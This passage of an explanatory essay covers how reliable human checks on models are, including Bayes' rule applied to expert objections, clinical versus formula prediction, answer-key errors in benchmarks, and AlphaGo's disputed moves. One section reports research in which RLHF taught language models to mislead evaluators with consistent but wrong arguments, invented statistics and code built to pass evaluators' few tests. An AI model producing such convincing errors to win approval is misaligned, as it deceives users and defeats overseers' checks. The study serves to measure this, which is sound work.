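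Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any image feature that explained the performance. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later found that the way staff took and processed the X-rays in two widely used collections affected the networks' predictions of race. Some of the signal may therefore come from hospital practice rather than from patients' bodies.

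A network trained to diagnose disease could use race as a shortcut, as the COVID-19 models used letters. If a hospital has underdiagnosed Black patients in the past, a network trained on its records could learn to do the same. A radiologist looking at the X-ray would see no sign of this, and a saliency map might highlight ordinary parts of the lungs. The hospital would be more likely to find the problem by comparing the network's error rates for patients of different races. This requires reliable diagnoses, but the hospital can do it without knowing which features of the image the network uses.

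## How reliable the people doing the checking are

Every check described so far depends on a person at some point. Someone has to decide that a curve looks wrong, write the rule that a program tests, or recognise that the letters on an X-ray have nothing to do with COVID-19. People doing this work sometimes approve outputs that are wrong and object to outputs that are right. If a model is rarely wrong, an objection to its output may well be a false alarm even when the person checking is fairly reliable, just as a positive result for a rare disease may well be a false alarm even when the test is fairly good.

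### How much an objection proves

Let $w$ be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong. Let $s$ be the share of wrong outputs that the expert objects to, and $f$ the share of right outputs that she objects to. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that an output is wrong once she has objected to it:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{s\,w}{s\,w + f\,(1-w)}$$

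The numerator is the share of all outputs that are wrong and draw an objection. The denominator adds the share that are right but draw an objection anyway.

In an invented example, a model classifies 1,000 scans as showing a tumour or not, and gets 100 wrong. A radiologist objects to 80 of the 100 wrong answers (80%) and 45 of the 900 right ones (5%), so 64% of her 125 objections are correct.

A better model replaces this one and gets 1% of the scans wrong. Its answers are also harder to judge, so the radiologist now objects to 50% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. She catches 5 of the 10 errors and objects to 198 of the 990 right answers, so 5 of her 203 objections are correct, or about 2.5%. The middle column below shows the results if the model had improved but her judgement had stayed as good as before.

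| Per 1,000 scans | Weaker model | Better model, same judgement | Better model, poorer judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Objections to wrong answers | 80 | 8 | 5 |
| Objections to right answers | 45 | about 50 | 198 |
| Chance that an objection is correct | 64% | 14% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the model accounts for more than half of the decline in the reliability of the radiologist's objections. Each objection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by the ratio $s/f$. In the first case the ratio is 16, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9. In the last case it is 2.5, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 2.5 to 99. An expert with a ratio of 1 objects to right and wrong answers at the same rate, so her objections carry no information about which answers are wrong.

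How the hospital should respond to an objection depends on these numbers. If it reversed every answer she objected to, the weaker model's 100 errors would fall to 65, because she would miss 20 and introduce 45 new ones. With the better model and poorer judgement, the same policy would raise errors from 10 to 203. Reversing a yes-or-no answer helps only when the objection is more likely to be right than wrong.

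A weak objection can still be a good reason to look again. The 203 scans on which the radiologist objected include 5 of the better model's 10 errors, compared with about 2 in 203 scans picked at random. If a second scan is cheap and a missed tumour is fatal, the hospital may want to follow up all 203.

People may get worse at judging models' answers as the models improve, because the remaining errors tend to be less obvious and more of the right answers may look strange, as a famous AlphaGo move did to commentators. Finding out whether this happens in a given field requires measuring $s$ and $f$ on tasks where somebody knows the right answers.

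### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with known outcomes for more than seventy years. The best-known early review is Paul Meehl's 1954 monograph, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, a person thinks the case over informally and may discuss it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the data.

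Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions made by formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

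Later evidence is more extensive and slightly more favourable to the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. The formula did better in 63 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference, so the expert did at least as well as the formula in slightly more than half. The studies do not support a general presumption that the expert is right when the two disagree.

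Kahneman and Klein also caution that the results don't prove the clinicians were incompetent. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians, and no study showed clinicians missing a strong and obvious clue that the formula used. The formulas did better because of weak clues, which people have trouble detecting and apply inconsistently.

An experiment by Lewis Goldberg, published in 1970, shows how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using the profiles of 861 patients whose category was already known. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that predicted that clinician's judgements from the test's 11 scales. He then compared the formulas with the clinicians on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although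 they only applied the clinicians' own habits consistently.

This is a reason to write expectations down and have a program apply them. A loan officer who believes that a higher income never makes an applicant riskier may catch a violation of that belief one day and miss a similar one later. The studies bear on checking only indirectly, though, because they asked people to make forecasts from scratch, whereas a checker sees the model's answer and only has to decide whether something is wrong with it.

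### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that a person should overrule a formula in one kind of case. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he broke his leg this morning. She should ignore the formula, which has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the records it is based on.

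Her objection is strong for reasons that a checker can look for in other cases. It rests on a definite fact rather than an impression, the formula did not include that fact, and everybody understands how it changes the outcome. People seldom raise such an objection to a correct prediction, so in the calculation above $f$ is very small and the ratio is large even if $s$ is modest.

The doctors' objection to the asthma curve was equally strong, because they knew about the intensive care and the model had no input for it. But what they knew applied to a whole group of patients, so it justified changing the model instead of overruling a single prediction.

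The exception is easy to abuse, because almost every case has something unusual about it and a person who wants to overrule a formula can usually find a reason. If the colleague had overruled the formula only because the professor seemed tired lately, she would have given up its advantage for a weak clue. People tend to be better at collecting information than at combining it, which suggests that the person should report facts like the fracture and leave the formula to weigh everything else.

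### When intuition deserves trust

Many objections come without a fact that anyone can state. The radiologist may only feel that a shadow looks wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein seemed unlikely to agree about how much such a feeling is worth. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. After several years of working on the question together, Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions that intuition must meet before it deserves trust:

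1. The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, even if nobody can say what they are.
2. The person has to have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and found that they had used a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who checked the nurses' judgements against those signs would have objected to some that were correct.

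Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Experts who forecast political events years ahead do not meet it either. Philip Tetlock's long study found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, did not wash his hands between patients, and was usually proved right because he had spread the disease himself. He therefore had years of apparently excellent feedback. The banker who withdrew support from a company and then watched it decline had the same problem.

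An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for the two conditions. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling was just as strong after he learned this. Confidence often reflects how consistent the information is, so an expert can object very firmly on the basis of a few weak clues that agree with each other.

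Professionals also tend to be expert at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors who judge accounts receivable well may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Checking a model is also a separate task. A radiologist may have read 50,000 X-rays and later learned the diagnosis in many of them, which is good training for reading X-rays. She has probably had far less feedback on which of her objections to a model were right. When people act on an objection, they often discard the model's output, and nobody finds out what would have happened if they had used it.

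A hospital could supply the missing feedback by slipping cases with confirmed diagnoses into the radiologist's work and recording what she objects to. That would give an estimate of her own $s$ and $f$, and might also improve her judgement.

### Watching people check a model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, directly studied how people check models in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. All participants who used a model got the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in their behaviour came from how the researchers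 presented the model.

The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two were a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and a made-up one-bedroom apartment with three, which people should have recognized as odd by common sense. The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price for the made-up apartment included $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few single occupants would want. This was a broken-leg case in which the unusual fact was easy to see.

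In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw a two-input model's weights were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, although everyone would have done better on average by copying it. On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see a model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than those who could not.

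The two-bathroom apartment was real, so the researchers could compare estimates with the actual sale price. People without a model came closest, those with a model did worse, and those who could see its weights did worst. On ordinary apartments, though, having a model clearly helped. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those elsewhere in the United States, gave similar results.

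The third experiment changed the order of events. Its 1,000 participants gave their own estimate for every apartment before they saw the model, and could then revise it. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between participants who saw a simple model's weights and those who used an opaque eight-input model. Telling people that the opaque model's predictions came from a human expert also made no significant difference. This time the participants who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the inflated prices.

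Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that stating their own estimate first had made them look at it. They tested the idea on 800 more people by showing half of them a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model than those who didn't. With it, estimates improved in both groups, and the groups no longer differed significantly. That fits the explanation well, although people in the earlier experiments may also have stuck to figures they had already entered.

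The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and an estate agent might well have noticed the bathrooms without help. The result also doesn't contradict the pneumonia case. The researchers chose the strange apartments by reading the model's weights, because they could see from the large weight on each bathroom where the model would go wrong. Reading a model helped people who had time to study it and design a test, but hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another.

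Professional training does not fully solve this problem either. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two explanation tools, one of which plots the curves of an explainable boosting machine. They concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

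The message about bathrooms worked much like the warning about shortcuts in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study. Somebody normally has to know about a fault before they can warn of it, but a program can flag unusual inputs without that knowledge by comparing each new case with the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend such a program, and also suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's. Both measures take little effort, but the second may reduce accuracy if people then stick to their first guess on ordinary cases.

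### When the answer key is wrong

When judges are unreliable, experts can instead write down the correct answers in advance, with plenty of time and with colleagues to check them. A program can then mark the model's work against those answers. This avoids hasty and inconsistent marking, but some of the experts' answers will still be wrong.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The share with wrong final answers is unknown, because the errors may include badly stated problems, but 42% is still high for a test written by specialists.

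The tests used to check software can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and a report in The Decoder describe an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which is 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests lower models' scores, but OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises them.

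OpenAI looked where faults were most likely, so the rate it found may not hold for the other 362 problems. But a model's failures are the right place to look for faults, for the same reason that most objections to a good model are mistaken. Suppose the key to a 1,000-question test has wrong answers for 50 questions, and any answer that differs from the key is marked wrong. A model that answers 600 questions correctly will have about 30 of those answers marked wrong, along with its 400 real errors, so wrong answers in the key account for only 7% of its apparent failures. A model that answers 980 correctly will have about 49 marked wrong, along with its 20 real errors, so wrong answers in the key account for 71%.

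A 5% error rate in an answer key does little harm when models are poor but serious harm when they are good. A perfect model would score only 95%, and a model that scored higher would have to be repeating some of the key's errors, perhaps because it had been trained on the key. Test makers can find many of the errors by checking every question on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, though models trained on similar data may also share a real mistake.

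### When approval becomes the training target

The judges' mistakes described so far were accidental and unrelated to the model. That changes when developers train a model to get people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. An output can get a higher rating by being more correct or by having mistakes that are harder to see.

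*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured which of these happened in two tasks. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a short program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

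The researchers knew the right answers, or at least had better judges than the evaluators. Three to five people had decided the answer to each question without a time limit, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the questions, the researchers ran RLHF twice, once with ratings of arguments from the same kind of task and once with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. Correctness hardly improved in any run, but approval rose in all of them. The last column of the table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

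| Task and source of ratings | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Even before the model's training, evaluators were wrong on the questions at least 40% of the time, where guessing between the two possible verdicts would be wrong 50% of the time. They had three minutes, which is not enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. After the model was trained on the task-specific ratings, their error rate was above 50%.

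In the first row, evaluators objected to about 59% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 35% after it, so RLHF lowered the $s$ of the earlier calculation. An estimate of their reliability based on the original model would have been much too high for the trained one.

The change seems unlikely to be due to a few gullible evaluators or a drop in effort, two explanations that Wen and colleagues considered. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, depending on the version. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

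Training changed the outputs. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and some included invented statistics. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer and cited its statistics as a reason. The trained model's incorrect programs were more tangled, so students gave up following the logic and relied on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

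The programming result needs some care, because no human ratings went into that training. The researchers had too few ratings to train a rating model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They had noticed that students typically wrote two or three simple tests, so it is not very surprising that the resulting programs got past people who check this way. However, the two-test reward was a realistic substitute for human ratings. Its verdicts correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. The students' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49.

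When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead of the evaluators' ratings, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the convincing errors came from the ratings, which contained the evaluators' own blind spots, and aren't an inevitable result of the training method.

Researchers had earlier built a detector that read a model's internal activity and could tell, almost perfectly, when a model deliberately trained to write faulty code was doing so. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their programs, and it did little better than guessing whether the code was correct. A detector that works on faults trained into a model deliberately may not work on faults that ordinary training produces.

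The models in the study were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and are now old. The evaluators were experienced but hurried, and could only accept or reject an answer. More time or more expert judges might have reduced the effect, though the study did not test this. But Chatbot Arena's visitors are often in a hurry too, and developers have used such ratings to train and advertise their models.

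A developer who has trained a model on approval therefore cannot use approval from similar people as independent evidence that the model is good. This is worse than building a shape constraint into training, because the model at least obeys the constraint, whereas training on approval can raise the approval rate while making approval a less accurate sign of correctness. The developer needs a measure that was not used in training, such as the 34 tests per problem that exposed the students' mistakes.

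## AlphaGo and the moves experts took for mistakes

Go allows a clean test of expert objections because the rules determine who wins, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four. Professionals commented on the games live, so they made many of their objections before anyone knew the results.

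### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In this match White received 7.5 points for going second, which ruled out draws. A win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. An early stone may not matter until a hundred moves later, which is too far ahead to calculate, so professionals rely on judgement and on conventions that players have built up over centuries.

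AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search, as Silver and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. The policy network gave every legal move a probability. The developers first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. They then had a copy of it play against itself and trained the copy to win games rather than predict human moves. The value network learned from self-play games to estimate the chance of winning from a position.

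The search explores possible continuations one at a time. At each position $s$, it follows the move $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the continuations tried after that move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum is the total number of tries for all moves. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. When a continuation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and by playing a fast game to the end. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

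For $P$, the developers used the network that imitated people, because it guided the search better than the stronger self-trained copy. The search therefore starts with moves a person would consider, but it is not limited to them. With $c$ at 5, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a second term of 0.05 after 10,000 tries of other moves and 0.5 after a million. The search will probably try the move eventually, and if the results are good, a high $Q$ will cause the search to keep exploring it.

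### Move 37

In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the edge and AlphaGo's was on the fifth. Professionals rarely press from the fifth line because it lets the opponent take territory along the fourth, which players traditionally consider too much to give away.

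One commentator said "I thought it was a mistake", according to Wired, and Lee took unusually long to reply. But the objection was mostly a first impression. Michael Redmond, the professional on the English broadcast, called the move creative and unique, and another professional, An Younggil, called it rare and intriguing. As the game went on, the professionals couldn't tell who was ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's estimates had favoured it from about the middle of the game. Lee resigned after 211 moves and said he had never felt that he was leading.

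AlphaGo might have won in spite of move 37, so its win does not prove the move was good. Better evidence came from KataGo, a later and stronger program. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis recommends one exchange of moves elsewhere and then the same shoulder hit. KataGo learned by methods similar to AlphaGo's and could share some of its errors, but it did not learn the move from the commentators.

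People often repeat that a human had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of playing move 37. Google, which developed AlphaGo, published the figure just after the match, "based on our data", and a statement on Google Arts & Culture attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations. It is presumably the policy network's probability for the move, so it is a model's estimate and not a count of what players did in such positions. Estimates this small are hard to verify, and one in two thousand would have meant much the same in practice.

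The figure also measures only how unusual the move was, so a terrible move would get a tiny probability too. Google gives the same one-in-ten-thousand figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which has a very different history.

### Move 167

Later in the second game, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators thought it looked like a blatant mistake. An Younggil suggested afterwards that such slack moves might be better read as a declaration of victory.

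His suggestion fits AlphaGo's training, which aimed to maximise the chance of winning rather than the number of points. Given a choice between an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a 99% chance of winning by 1.5 points, AlphaGo takes the second. A professional in the lead also wants to win, but usually values extra points as protection against a later mistake. The expert who calls the move slack is judging it by the margin, whereas AlphaGo selected it for the chance of winning.

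Anders Kierulf, who develops Go software, had the same suspicion after the first game. In *Four More Games*, he wondered whether to trust An's commentary, which had called AlphaGo's move 80 slack. He thought the program might have already calculated that it was winning and was removing the remaining risks.

However, this defence can also excuse bad moves, because a player who is far enough ahead can waste points and still win. The result of the second game shows only that move 167 did not lose the game. Judging whether the move sensibly traded points for safety would require comparing AlphaGo's chances of winning after it with its chances after the move the commentators preferred.

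### Move 79

By the fourth game, AlphaGo had won three times and some of its strangest moves had turned out well. It was ahead again when Lee played move 78, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a real mistake. NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. Until then, anyone who checked AlphaGo's play against its own estimate would have missed the mistake.

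AlphaGo then made a series of very odd moves. The Verge reported that commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or another unusual strategy that would work out. They were mistakes, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180. The commentators' hesitation was reasonable because AlphaGo had won three games, but people who have learned that their objections are usually wrong may stop raising them even when they are right.

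Someone who knew how such programs work was more likely to recognise these moves than someone who knew only Go. SmartGo's *Wishful Thinking* explains that this kind of search assumes some chance that the opponent will ignore a threat. A threat that any competent player would answer can therefore seem to improve the program's prospects, even though the exchange worsens its position. The objective that allows slack moves when a program is ahead can also produce hopeless threats when it is behind. Another commentator, David Ormerod, described moves 87 to 101 as typical errors of programs that search this way.

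The reason AlphaGo misjudged move 79 is less clear. The policy network had assigned Lee's move 78 a very low probability, so the search had probably explored it little before he played it. Once he had, the correct reply may have depended on moves too far ahead for the search to reach, or the value network may have been trained on too few similar positions.

The commentators were probably wrong about move 78 too. On the day, Redmond called it "really brilliant", and Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional, called it divine. But Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that by the next day Redmond had gone through the game carefully and was convinced the move "didn't actually work". It had won only because AlphaGo answered it badly. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after it. So in one game the experts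 hesitated over real mistakes and praised a move that a correct reply would have defeated, though it was still an excellent choice if it made AlphaGo err.

### What a finished game can settle

The objection that no strong player would make such a move was wrong about move 37 and right about the moves that followed move 87. All of these moves looked equally strange to the people watching, and the play that followed showed which were mistakes. The developers could not have identified the mistakes by looking, either. According to NPR, they said they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves.

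A game's result shows who won, but it is a much less clear guide to whether any single move was good, as the fifth game shows. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones, and spectators suspected another blunder. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version and later worked with DeepMind, examined the program's records for a commentary on the match. In *Challenge Match*, Fan (2016) reports that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had barely changed, and concludes that it was not confused as it had been in the fourth game.

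That is weak evidence by itself, because the estimate had also stayed high after the blunder at move 79. The rest of the game is stronger evidence. At move 60, AlphaGo played elsewhere on the board, where a continuation that would have failed before now worked because of the dead stones. Its estimated chance of winning rose from 56% at move 26 to over 70% by move 68, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144, and AlphaGo won the game.

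Even so, the exchange may have been a mistake. Fan calls it foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and says that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. He also thinks the unexpected gain made Lee overconfident and led to Lee's error at move 79. If so, AlphaGo benefited from an avoidable mistake by its opponent. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) says that an early move in this game looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective, although Hassabis had said on the day of the game that AlphaGo made a bad mistake early on.

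Judging a single move properly requires playing many games from the same position, some with that move and some with the alternative, and comparing the results. Both sides must be strong, because weak players might miss the reason a move succeeds or fails. Programs can play thousands of such games, but professionals could not, so they disagreed about some conventions for generations without settling them.

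### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind built a version called AlphaGo Zero that used no human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it started by playing at random against itself. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

That score does not isolate the effect of learning from people, because the two programs also differed in the design of their networks and searches. DeepMind's 2017 paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, includes a more direct comparison. The researchers trained a second network of the same design as Zero's to predict the moves in human games, then measured how often each network's top-ranked move matched the one a professional had played.

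The network trained on human games chose the same moves as professionals more often, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training. A developer who chose between them by agreement with experts would have picked the weaker player.

Early in training, more agreement with professionals went with better play. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, which professionals would almost never choose, and agreed with them more often as it learned. Once a player has learned most of what professionals know, though, the remaining disagreements include positions where it plays better than they do, and more agreement can then mean worse play. Some disagreements don't reflect a difference in skill, because a position can have several equally good moves.

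Go players have standard corner sequences, called joseki, that both sides regard as fair. During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several that professionals commonly use, and later preferred variations that professionals had not known. An expert who approved of its corner play early in training might well have objected to the stronger play that replaced it.

AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in an unexpected order. Teachers show beginners the ladder, a long zigzag chase that ends in a capture, in their first lessons. Zero mastered ladders only much later in training, so a test based on what human beginners know would have been a misleading measure of its overall strength.

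*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* uses Elo ratings, which show roughly how far programs later moved ahead of humans. A player rated $d$ points below an opponent should win a share $1/(1+10^{d/400})$ of their games. No human has exceeded 3,900, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. The difference of 1,285 points implies that the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The exact number means little, because researchers can measure such a high rating only by matching programs against each other, and opponents who look for a program's weaknesses can do better than its rating predicts.

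### Human play after AlphaGo

Professionals began to revise their conventions almost at once. According to Hassabis's account of the match, the Korean commentator Song Taegon said after the fourth game that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to a later version, AlphaGo Master. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying after the loss that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11.

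*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) measured the change using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. If the human's move left a 52% chance and the program's choice would have left 55% (invented figures), the human's move was three percentage points worse. The full analysis required 58 billion alternative game patterns.

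Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

This measure is somewhat circular, because it uses a program to score people who have learned from similar programs. A player who memorised a program's preferred opening would score well on those moves without understanding them. The measure is still far better than asking other professionals, since programs of this strength beat all of them.

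Other studies make it more likely that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that decision quality was fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points above its earlier level in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more. In a natural experiment studied by Shin and colleagues, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. If all professionals had been improving anyway, the army players should have improved too, unless military service held them back in other ways.

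Ke Jie's remark is too harsh on the older knowledge. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, in human games from the last 300 years, people's moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The similarity rose steeply after 2017, but it had been rising before any such program existed, so professionals were apparently slowly improving on their own.

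The standard experts use to judge a Go program has therefore changed. A professional who objected to move 37 in 2016 was applying conventions that many players later revised, so the objection rested partly on mistaken conventions. A professional today is less likely to object, but her approval is less independent because she has probably trained with a program. O'Keefe and O'Leary doubted the value of approval from the expert who supplied a system's knowledge, and approval from an expert who learned from the system has much the same weakness.

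### Explaining move 37 afterwards

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an attempt to teach people ideas from a chess program, and uses move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines had. That may have been true when AlphaGo played the move, but it did not stay true for long.

*AlphaGo Don't Care*, which Kierulf published on the day of the game, explains how the move fits AlphaGo's earlier play. At move 15, AlphaGo made a threat that professionals usually save for much later and never make without first extending along the bottom of the board. It added a supporting stone at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 made the plan work. AlphaGo also ended up with about ten points of territory there. Kierulf drew on the professionals' commentaries. His explanation uses ordinary Go ideas that a strong player can follow.

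Professionals also break conventions when they can see far enough ahead. A commenter in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* points to a well-known game in which Lee Sedol played out a broken ladder, a chase that fails to capture and that people associate with beginners. Another explains that a professional would seldom reach such a position because some of the moves leading to it look obviously bad. On this view, AlphaGo's advantage was mainly in finding move 37, which people could understand once they had seen it.

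Fan's commentary on the fifth game supports this for at least one other move. He says the professionals had not imagined AlphaGo's jump at move 40, but all agreed it was right as soon as they saw it, because it loosely connected groups of stones on both sides of the board. When experts can recognise a good move that they could not have found, their judgement is still a useful check on a stronger player. DeepMind's longer commentaries, which the American Go E-Journal (2016) announced that September, helped experts further by showing AlphaGo's own estimates beside analysis from Fan, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang.

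But these explanations came after people knew AlphaGo had played the move, and mostly after they knew it had won. Commentators also explained why Lee's move 78 was brilliant before Redmond worked out that it should have failed. A convincing explanation therefore does not prove that a move is good, or that an expert would have accepted it without knowing the result.

A fairer test would resemble the blind evaluation of MYCIN. Strong players would see a mix of unusual good moves and real blunders, without knowing who had played them or how the games ended, and would have plenty of time to analyse each one. They would probably accept move 40 of the fifth game easily, and might accept move 37 after some study. Move 58 would be harder to accept, since Fan could see AlphaGo's estimates and the rest of the game and still thought it looked foolish.

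## Errors in superhuman systems that simple rules reveal

An expert who calls a Go program's move foolish may be wrong, because the program may play better than she does. An objection based on the rules of Go or the laws of probability does not have this weakness, because those rules and laws apply to every player and forecaster, however good.

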